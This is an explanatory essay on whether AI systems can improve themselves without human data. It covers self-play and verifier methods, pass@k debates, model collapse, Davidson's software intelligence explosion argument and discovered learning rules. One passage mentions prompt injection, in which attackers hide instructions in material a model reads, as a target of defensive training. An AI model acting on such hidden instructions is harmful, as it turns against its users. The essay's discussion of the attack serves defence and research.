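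Harder questions need a better verifier. If a model answers only 10 of 1,000 questions correctly, a verifier that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones keeps 9 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so only about 8 percent of the new training data is correct. A verifier that works well on familiar problems can therefore fail on problems at the limit of the model's ability, where new data would be most valuable.

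Repeating the cycle helps less than it would if the verifier's mistakes were independent from one round to the next, because a wrong answer that the verifier accepts once will probably be accepted again. Suppose the model now gives right answers 69 percent of the time. If the mistakes were independent, another round would raise this to 95 percent. Once most of the remaining errors are ones the verifier keeps accepting, it can no longer remove them.

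Song and colleagues found a similar pattern when models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families judged their own answers, 128 per question, mainly in school and competition mathematics. For the smallest models, filtering answers by these judgments either didn't improve accuracy or lowered it, with nearly every method of checking. With some methods, larger models removed a larger share of their errors, and that share grew roughly with the logarithm of the computing used in pretraining. But when the researchers repeated the cycle, the gain from filtering shrank to about zero within a few rounds for models of every size, and the answers became less varied. Most models gained nothing on tasks that required recalling facts. The data-processing inequality would predict this, because a model that has never learned a fact has no basis for checking it.

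### AlphaProof

The ideal verifier accepts no wrong answers, and mathematics comes close to having one. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write theorems and proofs as code, and a program checks that each step follows. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which combines a neural network with a search to look for Lean proofs, much as AlphaZero looks for moves, and Lean checks any complete proof it produces.

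People have written relatively few problems in Lean, so DeepMind's researchers used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about one million mathematics problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. A bad translation does limited harm, because it is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Hubert and colleagues explain that for the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates many variants and trains on them before returning to the original.

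AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. With the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2 it solved four, which Nature Asia (2025) reports was equivalent to a silver medallist's score. AlphaProof needed several days of computing, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), whereas students have two sessions of four and a half hours. People had also first translated the problems into Lean by hand.

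AlphaProof still started with human data. According to Silver and Sutton, it first learned from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, and its RL algorithm then generated about a hundred million more. Lean kept errors out of the generated proofs.

### Models that write their own problems

AlphaProof got its problems from people, but *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write its own. Each task involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing. The model has to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python then runs the code to check the answer.

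The same model earns rewards for solving tasks and for proposing them. The proposer earns 1 − r, where r is the share of attempts that succeed, but earns nothing if every attempt fails. Proposing a task that the model solves one time in ten earns 0.9, while proposing one that it solves nine times in ten earns 0.1. This pushes the model towards tasks that are difficult but possible, as an equal opponent does in self-play.

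Zhao and colleagues began with a 7-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Its average score across coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4 percent, while the best comparable model trained on human-written problems averaged 48.6 percent. In mathematics alone its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent, even though it had practised only on code. Several models that had practised on human-written mathematics were still better at mathematics, and the best scored 45.8 percent.

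Larger models benefited more, with coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gaining 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. When the researchers rewarded the model only for solving tasks, and not for proposing them, its overall score fell by just 1.4 points, so most of the benefit came from practice on tasks that Python could check. "Zero" refers only to the reinforcement learning stage, because the model had already learned Python and mathematics from human-written text during pretraining.

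*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also uses no outside checker. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions. Another copy, the Solver, answers each question ten times, and the training treats its most common answer as correct. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for writing questions that resemble one another. The reward is highest when half the answers match. The Solver then trains on the questions where three to seven of its ten answers matched.

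Over three rounds, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters improved from 42.6 to 49.1 percent on mathematics tests, but its labels got worse. Huang and colleagues compared the labels for 200 questions from each round with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The labels matched 79 percent of the time in the first round, 69 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so these figures only approximate the labels' accuracy.

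Voting works when a model's wrong answers vary. Four right answers out of ten win if no wrong answer appears more than three times. On harder questions the Solver is more likely to repeat the same mistake, and the vote then selects that mistake as the label. In the fourth round the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell to 46.5 percent, still above its starting score. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round.

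Unreliable labels can still be useful for a while. In Huang and colleagues' own comparison, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero by about 3.5 points in mathematics on the 4-billion-parameter model, probably because R-Zero trained on mathematics questions while Absolute Zero trained on code.

Work in 2026 has tried to stop the labels from getting worse. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same decline in VisPlay, a self-training method for models that interpret images, where label accuracy fell from 72 to 61 percent over three rounds. In the paper's own method, a checker tests each claim in a description of an image. The method then uses templates to write questions from the description and compute the answers, so the model being trained doesn't vote on them. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts with a small set of easy questions that already have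 correct answers. Its model's labels became more accurate over three rounds, even as the questions got harder. Starting with 10 percent of the labelled data, the method outperformed ordinary RL trained on all of it.

Self-play has also spread to new kinds of tasks. *MM-Zero* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for text and images without any outside data. Its average score in visual mathematics rose from 50.7 to 54.1 percent in three rounds, and its average accuracy was still rising in the fifth, reaching 56.6 percent. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching for information, and reports that they matched or exceeded strong models trained on curated questions and answers. The search tool supplies outside information that the model's weights may lack. These gains are useful but much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's progress from random moves to superhuman play.

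### Whether RL adds ability

A model that scores higher after RL may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these two cases with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

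Suppose a test has two problems, and the model before RL (the base model) solves one of them 5 percent of the time and the other 1 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is 3 percent. After RL, the model solves the easier problem 60 percent of the time and never solves the harder one, so its pass@1 is 30 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves the easier one and has a 92 percent chance of solving the harder one, so its pass@256 is 96 percent. The trained model's pass@256 is only 50 percent. RL has raised the model's success rate on a single attempt tenfold but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

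In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) did better than their base models on one attempt at problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of scientific and mathematical questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its RL version at 128 attempts. In a separate RL run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent for a single attempt, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

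A model given many attempts can also reach a correct answer by guessing. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems the weaker model could solve. That fits the data-processing argument, since the stronger model is a source of outside information.

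In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model for much longer, on a wider variety of tasks, and with measures to keep its answers from becoming too uniform. They report that the trained model found strategies that its base model did not produce even with extensive sampling.

Later tests in competition mathematics mostly support Yue and colleagues. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count in which only 0 to 1 percent of the problems on two standard tests were solvable by the RL model but not the base model, at up to 1,024 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. One run is too little evidence for the paper's conclusion that RL "does not expand" what a model can do. If the test had 30 problems,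 the drop in pass@64 would be a single problem, from 20 solved to 19.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) sets a stricter standard for showing that the curves cross. The RL model has to be significantly ahead at some smaller number of attempts and significantly behind at some larger number, on the same problems. Length limits can also distort the comparison. In one setting, they cut off 30.6 percent of the base model's answers, which would make the base model look weaker than it is.

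*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the crossing. It treats a model as choosing among strategies that it uses on many problems, and RL as making some strategies more likely and others less. Once the strategies are specialised, every change that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on some problem. The proof assumes that the set of strategies is fixed, so it can't settle whether RL creates new ones.

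The clearest counter-example is *AuXSpec* (2026), in which a model learned through reinforcement learning (RL) to write formal specifications, precise statements of what a program must do. With 256 attempts, the RL model solved 96.3 percent of the roughly 300 problems, and its starting model solved 85.7 percent. The RL model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed only one that the starting model solved. It also did better with 8 attempts than the starting model did with 256. The gap was narrowing as the number of attempts approached 256, partly because the RL model had few problems left to solve. Even so, the result is hard to explain as the model giving up some of the range of problems it could solve in exchange for reliability.

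*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both sides could be right. It argues that RL improves simple steps the model can already manage, and that the model then combines them into solutions it could not produce before. For example, if a problem takes 20 independent steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success at each step to 90 percent, it solves the whole problem 12 percent of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it had only about a 0.02 percent chance of solving the whole problem in 256 attempts.

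The dispute is therefore partly about how many attempts should count. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution after an astronomical number of tries. If any number of attempts counted, AlphaGo Zero would have learned nothing new either, because its first random version could in principle have played any winning game. On the evidence so far, RL mostly makes models more reliable on competition mathematics, where base models can already solve most problems if they try often enough. It seems to extend the range of problems a model can solve when the starting model is weak and training includes problems easy enough to build on.

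### Model collapse

In 2023 and 2024, many researchers worried that models would deteriorate as they trained on text from earlier models. The best-known evidence is *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The text got worse with each generation, and by the ninth, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

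Rare content disappears first. Suppose 1 percent of articles mention a certain dialect, and each generation of a model trains on 100 articles written by the one before. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the first 100 mentions the dialect. If none does, no later generation can recover it, because each trains only on its predecessor's output. Larger samples slow the loss but don't reverse it.

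Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers keep their original data. When the researchers trained each new model on the original data plus the output of all earlier models, performance no longer collapsed. They showed this with models of language, images and molecules, and proved a version of it for linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to data.

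In the regression case, each generation adds some random error. If each new dataset replaces the last, the errors pile up, and after n generations the expected test error is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, generation i contributes only 1/i of the total, so its error shifts the result by only 1/i as much. Test error depends on the square of that shift, and the total is therefore proportional to

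1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, replacing the data makes the error 10 times as large, while accumulating it makes the error about 1.55 times as large.

Keeping the original data limits the damage but does not improve the model. In this calculation, the error is still higher than it would be without synthetic data. *Strong Model Collapse* (Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in a theoretical setting, even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a larger dataset from helping. To get better than the original data allows, a model needs some way to tell its good output from its bad.

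The self-play experiments of 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern. R-Zero has no human answers to check its labels against, and the labels get worse from round to round. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* keeps a small set of correct answers, and its labels improve. Self-generated questions can also make human data more useful. When Huang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with R-Zero and then on human-labelled problems, it scored 2.35 points higher than a model trained on the human-labelled problems alone. The collapse experiments are weak evidence about developers such as Xiaomi and DeepSeek, which keep large collected datasets and use graders to check the model's later work.

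### Checkable mathematics in late 2026

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems whose final answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of a revision that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

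Epoch, an organisation outside OpenAI, has therefore accepted that the model can reach these answers. Epoch is not fully independent, because OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and had access to many of its problems, although Epoch held some back. The automatic check covers only the final answer, and a model can reach a correct answer through a faulty argument. The score also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from data the model generated itself.

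On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, which it described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from an unreleased model that was also behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The manuscripts include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledges that the results without them could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

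Anyone with a complete Lean proof can rerun the check without trusting OpenAI or its model. A successful check shows that the proof supports the formal statement. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript says it means, that the proof adds no assumptions, and that the result is new. The manuscripts without Lean proofs need a full expert review, and outside mathematicians could not have completed one for most of them within a day of their release. Until they do, 722 is only a count of what OpenAI has published.

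## The case that automated AI research will cut the need for data

Lean and Python can check a model's work in mathematics and programming, but most jobs have no such checker, and few have a detailed record of how people do them. In an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson expects AI systems to get around this by first taking over AI research and then inventing a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a person does. This would happen during a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software does better research, and progress accelerates even though the number of computer chips hardly grows.

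### Three kinds of shortage

Davidson distinguishes shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. When quantity is short, a developer needs more of what it already has, such as articles like those in Wikipedia. When quality is short, it needs better examples of the same skill, such as an expert's worked solutions in place of a student's. When coverage is short, it has no examples of the skill. For example, it may have thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one.

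He also divides future progress into three phases. In the first, developers keep scaling up their AI systems until the systems match people at AI research. In the second, the software explosion takes place inside data centres. In the third, AI systems learn the other jobs in the economy. The first phase ends at what Davidson calls AI-human parity, when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with its human researchers and no AI developed after 2020.

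He thinks data shortages could significantly delay the first phase. Developers have plenty of code to train on, but little data that demonstrates research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. Skills learned through RL also transfer only weakly to other tasks, so companies may have to build training environments for most parts of AI research, and few people can build them. Transformer gives the example of training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. McIntyre's company needs expert attackers to design these tasks, and the supply is limited. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter expects developers to have spent tens of billions of dollars on environments by the time they automate AI research, and gives this as a main reason to doubt that an explosion could run on software alone.

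Davidson expects the quantity of data to stop mattering once AI systems do the research. Software progress means reaching the same capability with less computing and less data. If a new algorithm learns as much from one trillion tokens as the old one did from two trillion, a company with a fixed stock of text has in effect doubled its data. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment.

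Automated researchers still need chips to run experiments, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts a shortage of computing among the strongest objections to the idea of such an explosion. Davidson concedes that some new algorithms help only when developers train larger models on more data, so progress might be half as fast if computing stayed fixed. The returns to research are usually expressed as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. According to a forum summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, allowing for limited computing cuts one estimate of r about threefold, to below 1. Davidson could therefore be right that data will not stop an explosion, and limited computing could still prevent one.

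### Data beyond the human level

Davidson does expect quality to become a problem. Developers have improved their data mainly by drawing on skills people already have. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. These methods can raise quality only to what he calls the human-quality ceiling, the best data a company can easily get from experts or from things experts have made. To go beyond it, AI systems have to create better examples than any that exist.

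AI systems can generate their own training data in two ways. A system can write tasks that it cannot yet solve but whose solutions it can check, as in the self-play experiments. It can also think about a problem for a long time and then train on its best answer, so that it later reaches answers of that quality quickly. Both methods use scarce computing power. Davidson adds that many areas have been approaching the limit of available data for some time. He finds it plausible that progress in those areas hasn't slowed, and if so, the shortage probably has only a small effect.

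The second problem, which Davidson calls the paradigm tax, is a lack of training data about new techniques. AI systems will reach parity with human researchers with the help of millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs about present techniques, such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. When these systems invent a technique of similar importance, nobody will have written anything about it. A few AI-written papers won't make up for this while models still need many varied examples to master an idea. The systems may therefore work less well with their own inventions than with existing methods, and fall back below human researchers for a time. They could write the missing tutorials and practise the technique in thousands of parallel copies, but this would take time and computing. A company might also avoid a promising technique because teaching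 it would take too much of both.

Davidson would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. Developers spend around 20 percent of their computing on generating data, according to guesses reported by Transformer. As a rough calculation, suppose the same share applies during the explosion and computing limits the pace. If data above the ceiling takes three times as much computing to generate, each step needs 80 + 60 = 140 percent of the computing it needed before, so it takes 1.4 times as long. The computing needed for data would have to rise sixfold to double the length of a step. That leaves a fair margin, but nobody has measured how much computing data above the ceiling would take.

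### Constant and growing handicaps

A data shortage could delay AI progress without stopping it from accelerating. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Davidson supposes that AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. A data shortage might stretch these to 6 months and 1.5 months. Both stages would take 50% longer, but the second would still be much shorter than the first.

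The argument depends on the handicap staying roughly the same. Suppose that without a data shortage, three equal steps of progress would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, each two-thirds as long as the one before. The table shows the effect of a handicap that starts at 1.5.

| Handicap | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months |
| 1.5 at every step | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months |
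| 1.5, growing by a fifth at each step | 18 months | 14.4 months | 11.5 months |
| 1.5, growing by half at each step | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |

With these numbers, progress keeps accelerating as long as the handicap grows by less than 50 percent at each step. If it grows faster than that, each step takes longer than the last. The threshold depends on the assumed speedup. If each step would otherwise take nine-tenths as long as the one before, the handicap would need to grow by only 11 percent a step to cancel the acceleration.

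Davidson expects a constant handicap because no step above the ceiling can draw on human expertise. The loss of human data is the same at each step, but the work of replacing it could still grow, because filtered answers become less reliable as problems get harder. As R-Zero's labels got worse over three rounds, it needed about 1.27, then 1.45, then 1.59 labels for each correct one. That handicap grew by 14 percent and then 10 percent, which would slow the progress in the table without ending its acceleration. But in the fourth round the model itself got worse, and extra time cannot make up for that.

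R-Zero had no outside check, but AI researchers often have one. They can train two small models with different algorithms and measure which one better predicts text that neither has seen. The test works equally well whether a person or a machine proposed the algorithm. For this kind of research, the evidence favours something close to Davidson's constant handicap. The evidence supports it less for decisions whose results are slow to appear, such as which line of research to pursue for the next year. An AI system that has to judge its own ideas without such results is closer to R-Zero's situation.

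The paradigm tax could also shrink, since a learner that needs only a few examples doesn't need millions of tutorials. However, one reader of the Forethought essay doubted that a meaningful explosion could start before AI learned from as little data as people do. Research taste has to keep up with a changing field, and each change leaves only a few examples to learn from. Davidson expects people to keep doing the parts of research with the least data for as long as they do them better than AI. He thinks AI systems working alone could still match people by checking their work constantly and relying on their other strengths. An explosion might begin this way, but its early stages would depend on either human judgement or expensive substitutes for it.

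### Whether learning algorithms transfer

Davidson's central premise is that learning algorithms transfer between domains much better than trained networks do. A network that has learned chess is useless at Go because its weights encode facts about chess, but AlphaZero's combination of self-play and search, which produced those weights, can learn Go from scratch. Similarly, engineers designed the Transformer for language and later used it for images, sound and robot control. The human brain is another example, since it can learn string theory even though it evolved among hunters.

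The premise has good support, but these examples are only the successes. AlphaZero doesn't work unchanged in poker, where players can't see one another's cards. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* describes RL algorithms as brittle, because moving one from video games to robots, for example, takes substantial effort and computing to adjust its settings. Researchers can reduce this problem. The paper's algorithm, Dreamer, outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration.

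The comparison with evolution is also weaker than it looks. Davidson argues that AI companies have an advantage over evolution because they can test deliberately for transfer, whereas evolution never selected for skill at physics or accountancy. But brains evolved in the physical world, among other animals and people, so human learning shows only that an algorithm can transfer from one part of the real world to another. An algorithm that AI systems develop mainly on digital tasks would have to transfer from computers to the real world.

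Davidson proposes to approach this gap gradually. AI systems would develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and on a few real jobs, and repeat until it worked on all of them. An algorithm developed on mathematics and coding might have to learn the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. Success would be good evidence that the algorithm was general, although all these tasks run on computers that respond immediately.

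### DeepMind's machine-discovered learning rule

Researchers have already tried a small version of this plan. In *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published a method that lets a machine discover its own RL algorithm, which they call DiscoRL. In one precedent, *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, researchers let a machine learn one component of an existing type of algorithm and found that the result worked in unseen settings.

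People normally write the equation that determines how an agent's network changes with experience, such as the loss that AlphaGo Zero minimises. DiscoRL replaces this equation with a second neural network, the meta-network, which takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces targets for the agent's outputs. Training then moves the outputs towards these targets. Some of the outputs are action probabilities. Others are predictions that the researchers leave undefined, so that the discovery process can determine how they are used.

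The meta-network starts with random weights, so the agents learn nothing from its targets at first. A large population of agents trains on these targets, each in its own environment, and the researchers measure how much reward the agents earn afterwards. They use calculus to work backwards through the agents' updates and find which small change to the meta-network would have increased that reward. They make that change and repeat the process many times, then freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

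Oh and colleagues discovered a first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They tested it on ProcGen, whose games have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, neither of which they had used to discover the rule. They then added both to the training set and discovered a second rule, Disco103. They ran the final tests on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, none of which had been used to discover either rule. They report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing algorithms on a number of benchmarks, even in environments with very different observations and actions. The rules also improved as the training environments became more numerous, varied and complex. Some of the unlabelled predictions turned out to anticipate large rewards.

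This supports Davidson's premise within simulated games, but discovering the rule took a lot of experience. Disco57 performed best after about 600 million steps in each of the 57 games, or 34 billion steps in total, according to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*. Discovering Disco103 occupied 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores for 60 hours. Even a learning rule that later saves data can therefore take vast amounts of data to find, which is practical when a computer generates the data.

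Gaspard, an independent researcher, also tested Disco103 with small networks that read a few numbers describing the state of the game, instead of the large image-reading networks DeepMind used. He compared the rule with DQN, an older, human-designed algorithm, on six games with five agents each. After 4 million steps, Disco103 scored lower than DQN on four of the six. In Breakout, Disco103 averaged 1.6 points, DQN averaged 9.2, and agents trained with a random, untrained rule averaged 1.4. Disco103 led in Qbert by 874 to 409, and more narrowly in Seaquest.

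DeepMind discovered the rule on a set of games that included Breakout, so that result can't be explained by the game being new. Small networks, a different form of input, shorter training and unsuitable settings could all have contributed. The test doesn't contradict DeepMind's results, but it shows that a rule that transfers well to new games can still transfer badly to a different kind of learner.

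Gaspard's main experiment comes closer to Davidson's plan because he discovered a new rule using only computer-generated games. He generated games with random neural networks, kept those in which learning helped, and used 16 of them. Agents learned better with the resulting rule than with its untrained version on all 26 games he tried. So far, the rule works best on games like those used to discover it. It covered 96 percent of the distance from random play to DQN on four generated games he had held out, but remained below DQN on all six human-designed games. Gaspard ran the discovery only once, with about 225 million steps of agent experience, so more training or more varied games might close the gap.

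Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103, a learning rule discovered on single-player games, on tasks in which two or more agents learn together, so each agent's environment changes as its partners learn. In a short navigation experiment, a team trained with Disco103 improved considerably. But when the researchers paired the trained agent with its partner's original version, the pair did slightly worse than before training, so the agent alone had not improved. After eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a standard human-designed algorithm. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO did well with their usual partners but averaged 3.0 points with unfamiliar ones, compared with 10.0 for Disco103. A rule discovered on single-player games can therefore be useful when several agents learn together, but early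 results with familiar partners can be misleading.

All of these environments provide an automatic score. Results from them don't show whether a discovered rule could learn a job where success is hard to define, or learn it from as few examples as a person needs.

### Collecting the data for real jobs

Davidson sees four routes to human-level sample efficiency. Developers could improve how they train networks from scratch, though he is unsure this alone would be enough. Models could learn on the job by building knowledge in their working memory, which he thinks would require them to reason in internal representations instead of words. Models could also generate practice material from a small amount of real data. Finally, AI researchers could find an entirely new approach.

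A footnote to the Forethought essay estimates that language models learn from 100,000 to 1 million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. DeepSeek's corpus of 45 trillion tokens is consistent with the lower figure. It is 100,000 times the roughly 450 million tokens that someone would take in over 60 years at 20,000 a day.

If AI research closes the gap, Davidson thinks the remaining data could be collected quickly. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras on their heads. In four months they would produce about 333 years of recordings, which Davidson rounds to 300. A person might need three years to master the job, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person would have far more data than it needed. If the AI needed 100,000 times as much data as a person, it would need 300,000 years of recordings, which would take the same 1,000 people 300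 years to make. The plan therefore depends almost entirely on the earlier research succeeding.

Recording more people also can't make up for recording them too briefly. If a thousand managers record four months of decisions, none of the recordings will show how a decision turned out after two years. The recordings also have the weaknesses of any expert demonstration, such as containing few examples of recovering from mistakes. Reed goes further and thinks that the data needed for many tasks does not yet exist.

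Davidson is more worried that firms will refuse to share their data. Many depend on knowledge that competitors lack, and AI suppliers now win customers by promising never to train on their data. He suggests two ways an AI company might change this. It could pay a firm more than the firm's expected future profits, because the data would be worth more across the whole economy than to one firm. Or it could train a model that only that firm may use, which would preserve the firm's advantage.

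In another footnote, he shows how the first solution could fail. Three firms each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry's profits would rise from $3 to $9, so an equal split would give each firm $3. If only two sold, profits would be $5, but the third firm could then demand $4 because the AI company would still need its data. Each firm therefore does better by holding out while the others sell, so the deal that would benefit all three may never happen.

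Exclusive models avoid this problem but learn from less data. A firm with 20 people in one job could record less than seven years of work in four months. That might be enough for a learner as efficient as a person, but not for present methods. Davidson also mentions distrust of AI companies, employee resistance and privacy law as possible obstacles. He expects competition to overcome them once one firm in an industry adopts AI, and guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. His reasoning about competition is plausible, but it gives little reason to expect the same of hospitals, courts and other institutions that don't have to keep up with a rival.

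### How little data an ideal learner needs

AI might be able to learn from even less data than people need. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim in his 2008 story "That Alien Message", which imagines a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, he wrote, it would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation, though perhaps not the most likely one.

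The theory behind such claims comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. His ideal learner treats every computer program as a possible source of its data and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, so shorter programs count for more. It discards any program that contradicts the data seen so far and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest.

This learner makes at most K mistakes, where K is the length in bits of the true program. Each mistake eliminates at least half the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted wrongly held the majority. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after m mistakes it is at most 2^−m. The true program is never eliminated, so the total can't fall below that program's weight of 2^−K, and m can't exceed K. If a 1,000-bit program produces the data, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however much data it sees.

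Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for data that involve chance. If μₜ is the true probability that the next bit is 1, and Mₜ is the learner's estimate, then

Σₜ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K

where E is the average over possible data and K is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. Suppose it takes a megabyte, or 8 million bits, to describe the laws of physics, the apple, the camera and their surroundings. The total squared error is then at most about 2.8 million, while a single uncompressed colour frame of one million pixels contains 24 million bits. On volume alone, a few frames could teach an ideal learner a great deal.

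No computer can run this learner, because some programs run forever without making a prediction, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. A time limit on each program removes that problem, but there are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits, far too many to try. A real system has to search selectively, and the bound doesn't apply to it.

The bound also concerns predictions, and a learner can predict the next frame without knowing why the apple falls. This is the main point of a reply by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal. Many theories fit the same frames. The apple might be falling because the ground pulls everything equally, or because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. To arrive at Newton's theory, in which all masses attract one another, the learner would have to suppose there was an enormous mass out of view.

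Two apples in the same picture would not help. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, but this doesn't affect his argument.) A gentle breeze would push them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure such an attraction. titotal concludes that a learner needs observations that isolate the quantity in question, and that more footage of the same scene soon adds nothing. He reveals at the end of his essay that its pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by programs that contained no theory of gravity.

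The best reply to titotal is that Solomonoff's weights measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that states it, regardless of how long the program takes to run. Titotal had argued that general relativity is less plausible than Newton's theory partly because it takes more work to simulate. To a learner that already knew the geometry of curved spaces, Einstein's equation might be about as short as Newton's. If the learner also suspected that masses attract one another, it would have reason to consider both theories. Yudkowsky claimed little more than this, since he said only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses.

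The reply makes the claim easier to defend but less useful. An ideal learner would also consider a vast number of other hypotheses, and three frames would give it little reason to act on general relativity. Physicists distinguished general relativity from Newton's theory by measuring Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the sun. A more intelligent learner could think of such measurements sooner and learn more from each, but it would still need to make them or find them in existing records. Davidson's argument doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's claim, because people already show that a learner can master a job with a few years of experience.

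### How far AI research was automated by late 2026

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how much AI research AI systems already do. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning AI did at least large parts of it under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

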